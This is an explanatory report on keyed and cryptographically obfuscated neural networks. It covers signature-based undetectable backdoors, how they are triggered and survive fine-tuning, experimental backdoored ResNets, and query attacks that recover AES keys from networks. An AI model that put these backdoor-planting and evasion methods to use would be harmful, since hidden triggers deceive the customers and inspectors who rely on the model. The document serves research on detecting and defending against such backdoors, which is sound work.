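# Keyed and cryptographic obfuscation of AI models: what it protects against attackers who send queries

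## What is a keyed model, and what can an attacker learn by asking it questions?

A keyed model is a machine-learning model whose output, on some or all inputs, depends on a secret key. The key may be a string of bits, a secret rearrangement of the input, or a pattern hidden in the model's weights. Whoever holds the key can do things others cannot, such as unlock the model's full abilities or switch on hidden behaviour. "Obfuscation" loosely means hiding this mechanism, or the whole model, from its users. A company may want obfuscation to protect a model that was expensive to train, while a dishonest supplier may want it to keep a backdoor into a model it has sold.

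Some keyed models use tools from cryptography, whose security relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Others rely only on outsiders not knowing the key. Most attackers of a deployed model do not have its file, so they send inputs and read outputs. How much they learn depends on what the model returns, how the computation uses the key, and what they are trying to do.

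### Networks and their outputs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as an image's pixel values into a list of scores. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of *weights* and adds a vector of *biases*. In the notation of *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), layer *l* computes W⁽ˡ⁾x + b⁽ˡ⁾. Between the layers is a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU, σ(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives the example of a network that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "deny". Training adjusts the network's weights until it correctly sorts a large catalogue of past cases.

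The last layer of a network outputs scores called *logits*. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten, one per digit, and an application built on it usually reports only the digit with the highest score, called the *hard label*. An attacker can learn more from logits because they shift slightly with almost every small change to the input, while the hard label changes only when the input crosses the boundary between two answers.

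*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) compares a neural network with a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles data in blocks of fixed size. Both alternate linear and nonlinear layers, and extracting a network's weights through queries resembles recovering a cipher's key. But cipher designers ensure that flipping one input bit disturbs the nonlinear steps throughout, and networks aren't designed to do this. An attacker can exploit the fact that, in a small region around almost any input x, a ReLU network is exactly linear up to a constant: f(x + δ) = Fₓδ + f(x), for some matrix Fₓ.

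Queries can never reveal which of several equivalent sets of weights the owner has stored. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output the same. So does doubling the weights and bias feeding a ReLU neuron while halving the weights leaving it. "Recovering the weights" therefore means recovering them up to changes of this kind.

### Who can see what

An attacker with *query access*, also called black-box access, chooses inputs and sees outputs but has neither the weights nor the code. An attacker with *white-box access* has the full description of the model, including every weight. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), places gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. It also divides query attacks on classifiers into those that use the scores and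 those that use only the final label.

Research on hidden triggers, or backdoors, uses "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what the customer can inspect, rather than what the attacker can. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker is the party who trained the model. A backdoored model is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish it from an honestly trained one. A claim of undetectability needs to specify whether the tester has query access or white-box access, because the white-box claim is much stronger.

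### A public method and a secret key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Barak explains in his cryptography lecture notes, *CS 127*, that adversaries eventually work out a method that people use repeatedly, whereas users can always choose a new key. The key has to be random, because a fixed rule for choosing it would be part of the method, which the enemy is assumed to know.

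Applying this to a neural network requires deciding what counts as the key. In AES, the most common block cipher, the layers are public and the key is a short separate string. In a commercial network the weights are themselves the secret, and there may be no clear line between method and key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) separate the two in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. They assume the attacker knows everything about the architecture and training data except the key to a scrambling step that comes before the classifier. They also assume that the attacker cannot see values inside the system, and concede that anyone who could see the scrambling step's output would easily discover the key. Their design therefore depends on attackers having only query access.

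This report uses a few terms from cryptography. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplication of two large primes is a candidate, since computing the product is fast but finding its factors seems infeasible. It is only a candidate because the existence of one-way functions is still a conjecture, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

A *pseudorandom function* takes a key and an input and returns an output that nobody without the key can distinguish from random, even after choosing many inputs and seeing the results. It is the closest of these notions to a keyed model under query access, because its definition already lets the attacker choose any inputs.

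A *digital signature* scheme uses two keys. The secret signing key produces a tag for a message, and anyone can check the tag with the public verification key. Goldwasser and colleagues set a strong requirement that an attacker who has obtained signatures on many messages of her choice still cannot sign a new one. Cryptographers can build both signatures and pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, so both need only the assumption that one-way functions exist.

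"Infeasible" is defined relative to the *security parameter*, usually the length n of the key in bits. The honest user's work should grow only polynomially with n, for example as n², while the attacker's should grow so fast, ideally like 2ⁿ, that a longer key makes every attack infeasible. When n is small, an attacker can break any scheme of this kind by brute force.

A *reduction* ties a scheme's security to its assumption. For a signature scheme, it shows how to use any efficient program that forges signatures to invert the one-way function efficiently. If no efficient program can invert the function, then none can forge signatures. The proof covers only the attack it defines, by an attacker with the access it specifies, so it doesn't rule out forgery by a thief who copies the signing key off a disk.

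### Two locks with the same key

Take a model with a simple lock. It gives useful answers only when the input carries one particular 128-bit string, and otherwise returns the same refusal every time. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each refusal rules out the string just tried and carries no information about the rest. At a million queries a second, going through them all takes 3.4 × 10³² seconds, or roughly 10²⁵ years. (On average the search ends halfway, which is no comfort.)

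Suppose the same string is written as 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, and the refusal includes a count of how many characters were right. The attacker submits any string and notes the count. She then tries new values for the first character only, until the count changes. If the count rises, the new character is correct; if it falls, the old one was. This takes at most 15 tries, and she then repeats it for each remaining character. She recovers the whole key in fewer than 500 queries, and in about 240 on average. The key is as long and random as before, but the count lets her find each character separately instead of all 32 at once.

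The password check in Tenex, an early time-sharing system, had this flaw, as Lampson describes in *Hints for Computer System Design* (1983). The check compared the guess with the password one character at a time. At the first mismatch it stopped, waited three seconds and reported only that the password was wrong. But an attacker could place the guess in memory so that its first character was the last on a page and the next page did not exist. If the first character was wrong, the system rejected the password as usual. If it was right, the check tried to read the second character from the missing page, and the system reported that error instead.

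With 128 possible characters, this trick finds a password of n characters in 64n tries on average, compared with 128ⁿ/2 for blind guessing. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The designers had added a three-second delay to stop rapid guessing, but even with the delay, the attack takes less than half an hour.

Key length determines only how much work exhaustive search takes. Barak makes the same point with the German Enigma machine, which had about 10¹¹³ possible settings in theory, but which the Allies broke because they found shortcuts. A 128-bit key protects a model only if the answers, including everything else the attacker can observe, reveal nothing about the key. A network that returns ten logits to several decimal places gives the attacker much more information than an answer of "open" or "shut" would.

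The simple lock also works only if the attacker is limited to queries. Someone with white-box access can read the string in the code. Storing only the output of a one-way function applied to the string prevents that, but the attacker can still delete the check.

### What the attacker is after

An attacker may have any of four goals. The first, discussed so far, is to get the key. The second is to find a *trigger*, an input that switches on hidden behaviour and that, by design, only the key holder can make. These two goals exist only because the model has a key, but the other two apply to any model. The third is *model extraction*, which means rebuilding the model's function or weights from its answers. The fourth is to make an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. NIST classifies extraction as a privacy breach and adversarial examples as an integrity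 violation, which suggests that a defence against one may not help against the other.

A keyed model can be insecure even if nobody can recover its key. Barak gives an example of the same problem in encryption, a cipher that chooses an n-bit key at random, ignores it, and sends the message unencrypted. An eavesdropper can't guess the key with probability better than 2⁻ⁿ, because nothing she sees depends on it. The cipher therefore meets a rigorous definition of key secrecy, even though she can read the whole message.

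An attacker can copy or fool a keyed model without learning its key. Suppose a 128-bit string switches on some special behaviour in an ordinary classifier. A competitor who sends it many ordinary inputs and trains a new network on the answers may get a usable copy of everything except the special behaviour. The key also doesn't make the classifier harder to fool. NIST reports that, with recent methods, an attacker with query access typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries to create an adversarial example.

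Anyone who records a triggered input on its way to the model can also send it again, even without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore treat *non-replicability*, the property that seeing examples of triggers does not help anyone make a new one, as a separate guarantee. An undetectable design may lack this property.

In general, security against one attacker goal does not imply security against the others. The one exception is when the key is used to make triggers. Anyone who recovers the key can then make triggers, so if triggers are infeasible to find, the key is infeasible to recover. The converse does not hold, because an attacker may be able to find triggers without recovering the key.

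### Four things called obfuscation

The word covers at least four techniques, which hide different things from different people.

A *hidden trigger* is a keyed mechanism whose existence is secret. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm keeps a key that tells it how to alter an application very slightly, say in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. Here the attacker holds the key and the bank queries the model. An honest owner could use similar machinery as a lock, in which case the owner would hold the key and the attacker would query the model.

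A *secret input transformation* hides much less. Everyone may know it is there, and the key acts on every input instead of a chosen few. In the simplest version that Taran and colleagues test, the key shuffles the pixels of each image before it reaches the classifier. This is meant to stop an attacker from working out which pixels to change slightly to cause a wrong answer. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible orderings, so nobody will find the right one by trying them all, but as with Enigma, the number of possibilities doesn't rule out a shortcut.

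With *scrambled weights*, the owner encrypts or shuffles the stored numbers so that the model produces nonsense until the key restores them. This protects against someone who steals the file, but not against someone with query access, because the model they query has already been restored and gives the same answers as the original. The scrambling must also stop the model from working without the key. Reordering neurons along with their connections doesn't do this, because it changes how the file looks but not what the model computes.

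*Cryptographic program obfuscation* is the most ambitious of the four techniques. It rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Cryptographers have several formal definitions of "as little as possible", which differ greatly in strength. Or Zamir, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the result would look like "some long list of crappy lines" that somehow computes the right thing. Obfuscation hides whatever the program already contains, including any key, but does not add a key to a model. It is meant to protect against an attacker who has the code and can read every line.

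## What does a proof based on digital signatures promise?

The hidden trigger has the simplest security proof of the four techniques. Goldwasser and colleagues build their trigger from a digital signature scheme, and it works on any classifier without retraining. They first present a cruder version that uses no cryptography but achieves part of what the signature does.

### From a checksum to a signature

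In the crude version, the trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. A small circuit beside the network computes whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates. If all n results match the secret string, the circuit overrides the network and outputs the sign of one coordinate chosen in advance. Otherwise, the network's output is used. The key holder can trigger the override on any input and choose the output by flipping the signs of at most n + 1 coordinates, one per group to match the secret string and one to set the output.

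The checksum works like the 128-bit lock with a longer combination (Goldwasser and colleagues give 2,048 as an example for n), so a tester who makes q queries hits the right string with probability at most q/2ⁿ. It is therefore already undetectable to anyone who can only send queries, and this requires no unproved assumption. But anyone who knows the grouping and sees a single triggered input can compute its n parities, which are the key, and then trigger the override on any input. Anyone who reads the code also finds the key.

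A signature scheme fixes both problems. Suppose signatures are n bits long and the input is a longer string of bits. The model reads the input as three parts (w, y, σ), where σ is a candidate signature of n bits, y is a single bit and w is everything else. The trainer generates a signing key and a verification key, keeps the first and builds the second into the model. If h is the original model, with outputs between −1 and 1, the altered model g is

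g(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

In the loan example, let +1 mean "approve". To get an application approved, the key holder sets y = 0, signs (w, 0) and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. In an ordinary application, the last n bits come from the customer's data, and the chance that they form a valid signature is negligible.

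Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a hidden trigger of this kind that is non-replicable and that a tester with query access cannot detect.

### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

The proof is a reduction. Suppose someone has an efficient program that finds an input on which g and h give different answers. A forger who knows a verification key but not the matching signing key could use the program as follows.

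The forger trains an ordinary classifier h and attaches a verifier containing the verification key, which gives her g without any secret. She then runs the program on g, answering its queries by evaluating g. The program returns an input (w, y, σ) on which g and h differ. Since g differs from h only when the verifier accepts, σ must be a valid signature on (w, y). The forger should have been unable to make this signature, so if the signature scheme is secure, no such program exists.

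Undetectability follows almost at once. A tester who queries g gets the same answers h would give until one of her queries contains a valid signature, which the forger can detect by running the verifier on every query. So her chance of telling the two models apart is no greater than her chance of forging a signature during the test, which is negligible. The same argument shows that g is about as accurate as h on the bank's data. If g were noticeably less accurate, the bank could find differences, and hence signatures, just by running the model on ordinary applications.

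The proof doesn't cover a tester with unlimited computing time, who could simply try all 2ⁿ signatures for some message.

### What a reader of the code can do

The forger in the reduction could also have given the program the complete code of g, because that code contains only h and the public verification key, and she has both. With the signature, unlike the checksum, even an attacker who has white-box access and reads all of g's code therefore cannot find an input on which g and h differ.

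Someone who reads the model's code can, however, see the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, and Kim, one of the four, told Quanta Magazine that it might just be a separate piece of Python code attached to the network. A bank that inspects the file can therefore discover the backdoor, though the theorem still stops it from working out how to use it. The bank can also delete the verifier, or replace the verification key with one of its own and take over the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a trigger that is both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with white-box access. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves both, but only for models that even an honest supplier would have put through indistinguishability obfuscation.

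A customer who never reads the weights may still change them by training the delivered network a little further on new data. This usually leaves the signature trigger intact. Gradient descent adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would affect the output on some training example. The customer can't produce valid signatures, so the verifier rejects all her examples. If the verifier ends in a ReLU or a hard threshold, small changes to its weights don't affect that rejection, so their gradients are zero and training leaves them unchanged.

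Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network immune to gradient descent. They combine three copies of the network and add a final neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight can alter at most one vote, which cannot change the majority, so the gradient is zero everywhere, whatever the customer is training for. This seems excessive as a way to hide a backdoor, because a customer whose network does not respond to training at all will probably investigate. Other methods may still remove a backdoor that survives gradient descent. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the true labels of the data.

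### Why old triggers do not give new ones

The definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both have the model's full code. Only the first can ask the key holder for triggered versions of as many inputs as she likes, choosing each input after seeing the previous triggered version. Each attacker tries to produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers from the model, and the first may not submit a triggered input that she was given. The trigger is non-replicable if the first attacker's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than what the second could achieve.

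The proof has two cases. If the first attacker's new input carries a valid signature, she has forged it. This step needs *strongly* unforgeable signatures, meaning that nobody can turn one valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. Otherwise she could make a new trigger by altering the signature in an old one. Strongly unforgeable schemes also exist if one-way functions exist.

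If the new input carries no valid signature, the first attacker didn't need the examples. To show this, the second attacker can generate her own key pair and put her verification key into a copy of the model. She then answers the first attacker's requests as the key holder would and gets a pair of inputs of the same kind. Because the pair doesn't depend on either key, it also works on the original model.

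This means a customer who buys one doctored application from the bank's dishonest supplier can't work out how to doctor another. The signature covers w and becomes invalid if any bit of w changes.

### What the theorem leaves out

The definition has to be comparative because h may have adversarial examples of its own. g and h give the same output on every input without a valid signature, so any such input that fools h also fools g. Non-replicability means that nobody without the key can find an adversarial example only if the training procedure guarantees that h has none. In that case, the theorem also creates a problem for certifying robustness, because no efficient test through queries can tell the robust h from g, which has an adversarial example near every input.

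Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the 2022 analysis does not address whether someone without the key could make adversarial examples as strong as the key holder's. They argue that this makes it hard to say how much power the key gives. It may not give much on an ordinary image classifier, where attackers without the key routinely cause wrong answers with changes too small to see. The signing key still lets its holder choose the answer and get it every time without sending any queries first, but it matters most on a model that is otherwise hard to fool.

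The signature also does not hinder model extraction. A copy trained on the model's ordinary answers will lack the signature trigger, as it would any other trigger, so an owner who planted it as a mark of ownership cannot use it to identify the copy.

The proof also treats inputs as strings of bits, whereas a neural network takes real numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that one could read the sign of each number as a bit. But putting cryptography inside a network can make it insecure. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the natural neural-network version of the AES cipher by sending it numbers other than 0 and 1 in place of bits, though it also gives a provably secure way to build one.

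### Signatures as a defence

Three years before the backdoor construction, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used signatures for the opposite purpose in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They wanted a classifier whose adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find. Most earlier proofs of robustness tried to show that no adversarial examples exist within some distance of an input, which is a much stronger requirement. Cryptographers rarely require that much. Encryption with a short key is useful even though an attacker with unlimited time could find the key.

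The method starts from any classification problem and any classifier h, however fragile. It changes the problem so that every input x comes with a signature on x. The new classifier first checks the signature, then returns h(x) if the signature is valid and gives no answer otherwise. An attacker who changes x slightly needs a signature on the altered version, which she can't forge. She may be able to find another valid signature on the same x, but this doesn't help her because h(x) stays the same.

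Garg and colleagues generate a fresh key pair for each example and attach the verification key to it. With one key pair for the whole problem, nobody could generate new examples without the secret signing key, and the learner would need the verification key as extra information besides the data. If extra information were allowed, one could simply give the learner a robust classifier. To stop an attacker from replacing the attached key with her own and signing whatever she likes, Garg and colleagues store the key in an error-correcting code, a redundant encoding from which one can recover the original even after many bits have changed. Replacing the key then requires changing more bits than the attacker is allowed.

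Let α be the error rate of h on untampered inputs, and let n be the length of the encoded key. Garg and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker who may change up to some constant fraction of n bits can raise the error rate only negligibly above α. An attacker with unlimited time can do as well as against h alone by also changing the few bits of the signature. The gap between the two attackers is wide only if the signatures are very short, so the proof assumes one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, a stronger assumption than the backdoor theorem needs.

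Some systems must always give an answer, such as a car reading a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues give a second construction for these systems, in which the correct label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. Each input contains n copies of the signature, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker must forge a signature. To turn a 1 into a 0, she must spoil all n copies, which requires changing more of the input than she is allowed to. The classifier makes no errors on untampered inputs and almost none against computationally efficient attackers, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can make it wrong half the time. However, the task was invented for the proof, and the classifier only checks signatures rather than recognising pictures or text.

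The first construction comes closer to natural data. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) describes the approach as requiring attackers to provide a valid signature with their inputs, so using it on photographs would require someone to sign each one before an attacker can alter it. A camera could do this, and its signature would expose any later change to the file. But if the attacker puts a sticker on the traffic sign itself, the camera signs a picture of the sticker. The per-example keys are another weakness, because an attacker who can submit any input, rather than a slightly altered version of someone else's, can generate a key pair and sign it herself. In both cases the classifier behind the check is as easy to fool as before, because the signature authenticates the input but doesn't help the classifier recognise a traffic sign.

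Garg and colleagues present their result as the first proof that computational hardness can help at all, and list image classification as an open problem. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, had proved that hardness gives no protection when the n coordinates of an input are all independent of one another. If a classifier has even a small constant error rate on such inputs, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only about √n coordinates. The two results are compatible because a signature depends on the message it signs, so the coordinates in Garg and colleagues' inputs are far from independent. The pixels of a photograph aren't independent either, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. But photographs don't come with signatures, and nobody has found a natural feature of them that gives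 the same protection.

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If there is a noticeable gap between what efficient and unlimited attackers can do to a classifier, then, under mild conditions, some problems in NP are hard on average. So any defence of this kind must rely on a hardness assumption. They leave open whether such a gap would also imply that one-way functions exist.

### A working version

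The 2022 paper that introduced the construction included no experiments. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra ran some in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attaching a signature verifier to ResNet image classifiers. For signatures, they used Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme with 64-byte signatures, and Dilithium2, a lattice scheme with 2,420-byte signatures. They tested the classifiers on 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images scaled to 224 by 224.

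To trigger the backdoor, the attacker writes a short message and a signature on it into the lowest bits of certain pixels, where the change is invisible. The message contains some text and the image's true label. A decoder reads those pixels and passes the contents to the verifier. If the signature is valid, a switch alters the network's scores so that a wrong class scores highest. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, too few to hold the roughly 19,000 bits of a Dilithium2 signature, so the researchers tried that scheme only on ImageNet.

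| Test images | Signature scheme | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy with misplaced signature | Accuracy with valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

These figures show that the switch works, but not that outsiders are unable to operate it, which depends on the signature schemes. They also apply only if the attacker's image reaches the decoder unaltered. A single misplaced pixel disables the trigger, so a service that compresses or resizes uploaded images before decoding them would probably disable it by accident.

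The design also differs from the one Goldwasser and colleagues analysed, in which the signature covers all the rest of the input. Here the signature covers only the text and the label, which are both written into the image. Someone who obtains one triggered image could therefore copy the lowest bits of the relevant pixels into another image, and the verifier would accept them. This would create a new trigger without forging a signature. Ngo and colleagues call their backdoor non-replicable, but as described it can be replicated. Signing a digest of the remaining pixels along with the message would fix this.

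Decoding the signatures is also slow. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet, decoding a Dilithium2 message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the classification. The relative overhead was smaller for larger networks, and the researchers suggest reducing it by decoding in parallel. They timed triggered images, but their algorithm runs the decoder on every image, because there is no way to tell beforehand which ones carry a signature. A customer who knows roughly how fast ResNet-18 should be could therefore become suspicious without opening the file. This doesn't contradict the proof of undetectability, which covers only the model's outputs and, like the designers of Tenex, leaves out everything else an attacker can observe.

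Ngo and colleagues also use the verifier to benefit the model's owner in three ways. One is a watermark, a hidden behaviour that lets an owner later prove that a model is hers. With valid signatures, the model gave the owner's chosen labels on all 100 trigger images. Without them, it did so on 14% of the 100 images for CIFAR-10 and none for ImageNet. The researchers concede that this doesn't stop anyone from using the model's answers to copy it, and suggest limiting queries or requiring users to authenticate.

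The second use of the keyed model is authentication. Users with a valid key get the normal accuracy of 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet. Without one, they get scrambled answers with an accuracy of 9.91% and 0.09%, about the same as random guessing. The user submits her signing key along with the images, and the system makes the signature for her. Signature schemes are designed so that nobody has to reveal that key, so a system that collects it is in effect using it as a long password.

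The third use is to trace leaks by giving each customer's copy its own labels for the trigger images. In a simulation with 100 users, each copy matched all of its own labels and at most 23% of any other user's labels on CIFAR-10, or 2% on ImageNet.

In all of these systems, the verifier is a separate circuit beside the network, connected to it only at the output. The verifier therefore avoids the problem of real-valued inputs, because the decoder reads the stored bits of each pixel. But anyone who has the file can disconnect the verifier and keep the classifier, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their applications work only while outsiders are limited to queries. Building the verifier into the network's own layers would make it harder to spot. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can be done without making a deep network deeper, and that four layers are enough with certain lattice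 signatures, but they could not prove that someone reading the weights would fail to notice it.

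## Does a cipher stay secure when it runs inside a neural network?

Cryptographers define a cipher only on strings of 0s and 1s. Code that runs beside a network can check that its inputs are bits, but a cipher or verifier built into the network's layers receives whatever numbers the user or the earlier layers send. A ReLU network also returns answers for inputs such as 0.3 or −7, and Gerault and colleagues (Eurocrypt 2026) found that those answers can reveal the whole key.

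Adi Shamir, one of the four people behind this result, says in his slides that Goldwasser and colleagues, who allowed only bits as inputs, were "technically correct" but "missed all the fun".

### A lock made from one neuron

A single ReLU neuron can act as a password lock. Suppose the password is 101 and the neuron computes

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

At (1, 0, 1) the sum inside the brackets is 1, so the output is 1. At the other seven inputs the sum is 0 or negative, so the output is 0. Gerault and colleagues call this a *corner function*, because the eight inputs are the corners of a cube and the output is nonzero at only one of them. For a longer password, the neuron adds the coordinates where the password has a 1, subtracts those where it has a 0, then subtracts one less than the number of 1s in the password.

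An attacker who can send only bits has to guess an n-bit password, which takes up to about 2ⁿ queries. If she can send real numbers, n queries are enough. For a 3-bit password, she starts at the centre of the cube, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and raises one coordinate at a time by n = 3.

| Query | Sum before ReLU | Output | Password bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
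| (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The same method works for a password of any length n. At the centre the sum is 1 − n/2, whatever the password is. Raising a coordinate by n brings the sum to 1 + n/2 if that bit of the password is 1, and to 1 − 3n/2 if it is 0, so the attacker can tell the bit from whether the output is positive. An attacker can therefore break a 128-bit lock of this kind with 128 queries instead of about 10³⁸.

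The lock is weak because the neuron's output is zero at every corner of the cube but one, yet positive on half of all space. A flat plane separates the two halves. Near the cube, the plane cuts off only that corner, but a query far from the cube is about equally likely to land on either side, so an attacker can learn a full bit from each answer.

Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 protects a single corner function, but not a cipher, which contains many of them. Inside the cube, a single corner function outputs 1 − d, or 0 if that is negative, where d is the sum of the distances of the coordinates from the right corner. The output is therefore nonzero only when d < 1. No point is that close to more than two corners, so each query tests at most two passwords and the attacker is back to guessing.

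### Building AES from corners

AES-128 encrypts a 128-bit block with a 128-bit key. It first XORs each bit of the plaintext with the corresponding bit of the key, which gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. It then runs ten rounds. Each round replaces each of the block's 16 bytes using a fixed table, the *S-box*, rearranges the bytes, mixes them (except in the last round), and XORs the result with a 128-bit *round key* computed from the main key.

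Nobody has managed to train a network to do this from examples. A good cipher destroys the simple patterns that training relies on, and the resulting networks memorise their examples without being able to encrypt anything new, as Gerault and colleagues note. They set the weights by hand instead. Any function of a few bits is a sum of corner functions, one for each input where the answer should be 1. Each output bit of the S-box is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible bytes, so it takes 128 neurons, and the whole S-box takes 1,024. XOR takes only two neurons:

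XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

Here x is a bit of the plaintext and k is a bit of the key, which the network stores among its weights. The researchers call this the *natural implementation* of AES. It gives the correct ciphertext for every binary input but, in their words, "computes something weird otherwise".

### Reading the key from a nudge

The two terms of the XOR formula add up to |x − k|. Suppose the attacker sends a plaintext twice, setting one bit to 0.1 the first time and −0.1 the second. If the key bit k is 0, the XOR gives 0.1 both times, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers and the two ciphertexts match. If k is 1, the XOR gives 0.9 and then 1.1, and the ciphertexts almost always differ. The attacker learns the key bit by checking whether the ciphertexts match, then moves on to the next bit.

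This test is impossible with binary inputs, because the attacker can only change x from 0 to 1, which changes the XOR's output whether k is 0 or 1.

Adding more rounds doesn't stop the attack, because identical numbers stay identical however many rounds they pass through. The mixing that makes AES strong on bits even helps the attacker, since it carries a small difference at the start through to the ciphertext. The attack also works on other formulas for XOR. With 2ReLU(x − k − ½) + 2ReLU(k − x − ½), for example, the output is flat around x = 0 if k = 0 and sloped if k = 1, so one small change to x from 0 reveals k. Gerault and colleagues also describe a version of the attack for networks that use the smooth sigmoid function instead of ReLU.

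In tests on all ten rounds of AES-128, the attack recovered the key every time. In the sample run published with the code, it found all 128 bits with 512 pairs of queries, four for each bit. The conference's reviewers reproduced the results.

AES is far stronger on ordinary bits than inside a neural network. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* improves an attack on a version of AES-128 cut down to seven rounds. The improved attack avoids guessing one of nine key bytes, which reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256, but it still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), nobody has run it in full because it would take far too many resources. The neural attack exploits the network's answers to inputs outside the cipher's definition and finds no flaw in AES itself.

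### Why clamping the inputs fails

A network can clamp each input with two neurons, using ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves those in between unchanged. A ReLU network can't turn every number into a bit, because its output changes continuously with its input and so can't jump from 0 to 1.

The clamp lets the attacker nudge a 0 upwards but not downwards, so comparing 0.1 with −0.1 no longer works. She can attack the S-box instead. She picks one byte of a binary plaintext and changes each 0 to a small number ε and each 1 to 1 − ε. After the XOR with the key, the eight numbers are still ε away, in each coordinate, from a corner of an eight-dimensional cube. This corner is the byte that the S-box would have received without the nudge.

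The nudge lowers every S-box output bit that should be 1 and doesn't change those that should be 0. If a bit should be 1 at this corner, the corner has its own neuron for that bit, whose output drops from 1 to 1 − 8ε. If the bit should be 0, the corner has no neuron. The nearest corners with neurons are at a total distance of at least (1 − ε) + 7ε, which is more than 1, so their neurons still output exactly 0.

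The S-box returns eight zeros for only one input, the byte 01010010. The attacker tries all 256 values of the plaintext byte, sending each with and without the nudge. For one value, the nudge doesn't change the ciphertext, so she knows that this plaintext byte XORed with the key byte is 01010010. If the value is 11000011, for example, the key byte is 11000011 XOR 01010010, or 10010001.

She repeats this for the other 15 bytes, for a total of 16 × 256 = 4,096 pairs of queries. The researchers used the same number in their sample run and again recovered all 128 bits. As with the lock that counts correct characters, the attacker can confirm each byte of the key separately.

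### Blanking out everything between the bits

Gerault and colleagues repair the network by adding layers around the cipher, without changing the cipher itself. The first addition is a steeper version of the clamp:

STEP(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)).

It turns everything below ⅓ into 0 and everything above ⅔ into 1. Only numbers between ⅓ and ⅔ come out as fractions. The researchers call the set of inputs with at least one coordinate in this range the *danger zone*. The other addition is a mask, which makes the network output nothing but zeros there. For each coordinate it computes

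RECT(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔) + ReLU(x − 1)).

This is 0 at x = 0, climbs to 1 at ⅓, stays at 1 until ⅔ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Outside the range from 0 to 1 it is always 0. The mask is the sum of RECT over all the coordinates, and the network subtracts it from each output bit and replaces negative results with 0. (Shamir's slides print RECT without the factor of 3. It would then reach only ⅓, although the argument needs the mask to be at least 1 everywhere in the danger zone.)

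STEP leaves binary inputs unchanged and the mask is 0, so the network still encrypts them correctly. If one bit of the plaintext is 0.9 instead of 1, the mask is 0.3, which lowers every 1 in the correct ciphertext to 0.7. If the bit is 0.5, the ciphertext is all zeros. Shamir compares this to a theatre that fades to black while stagehands change the furniture, then fades in on the new scene.

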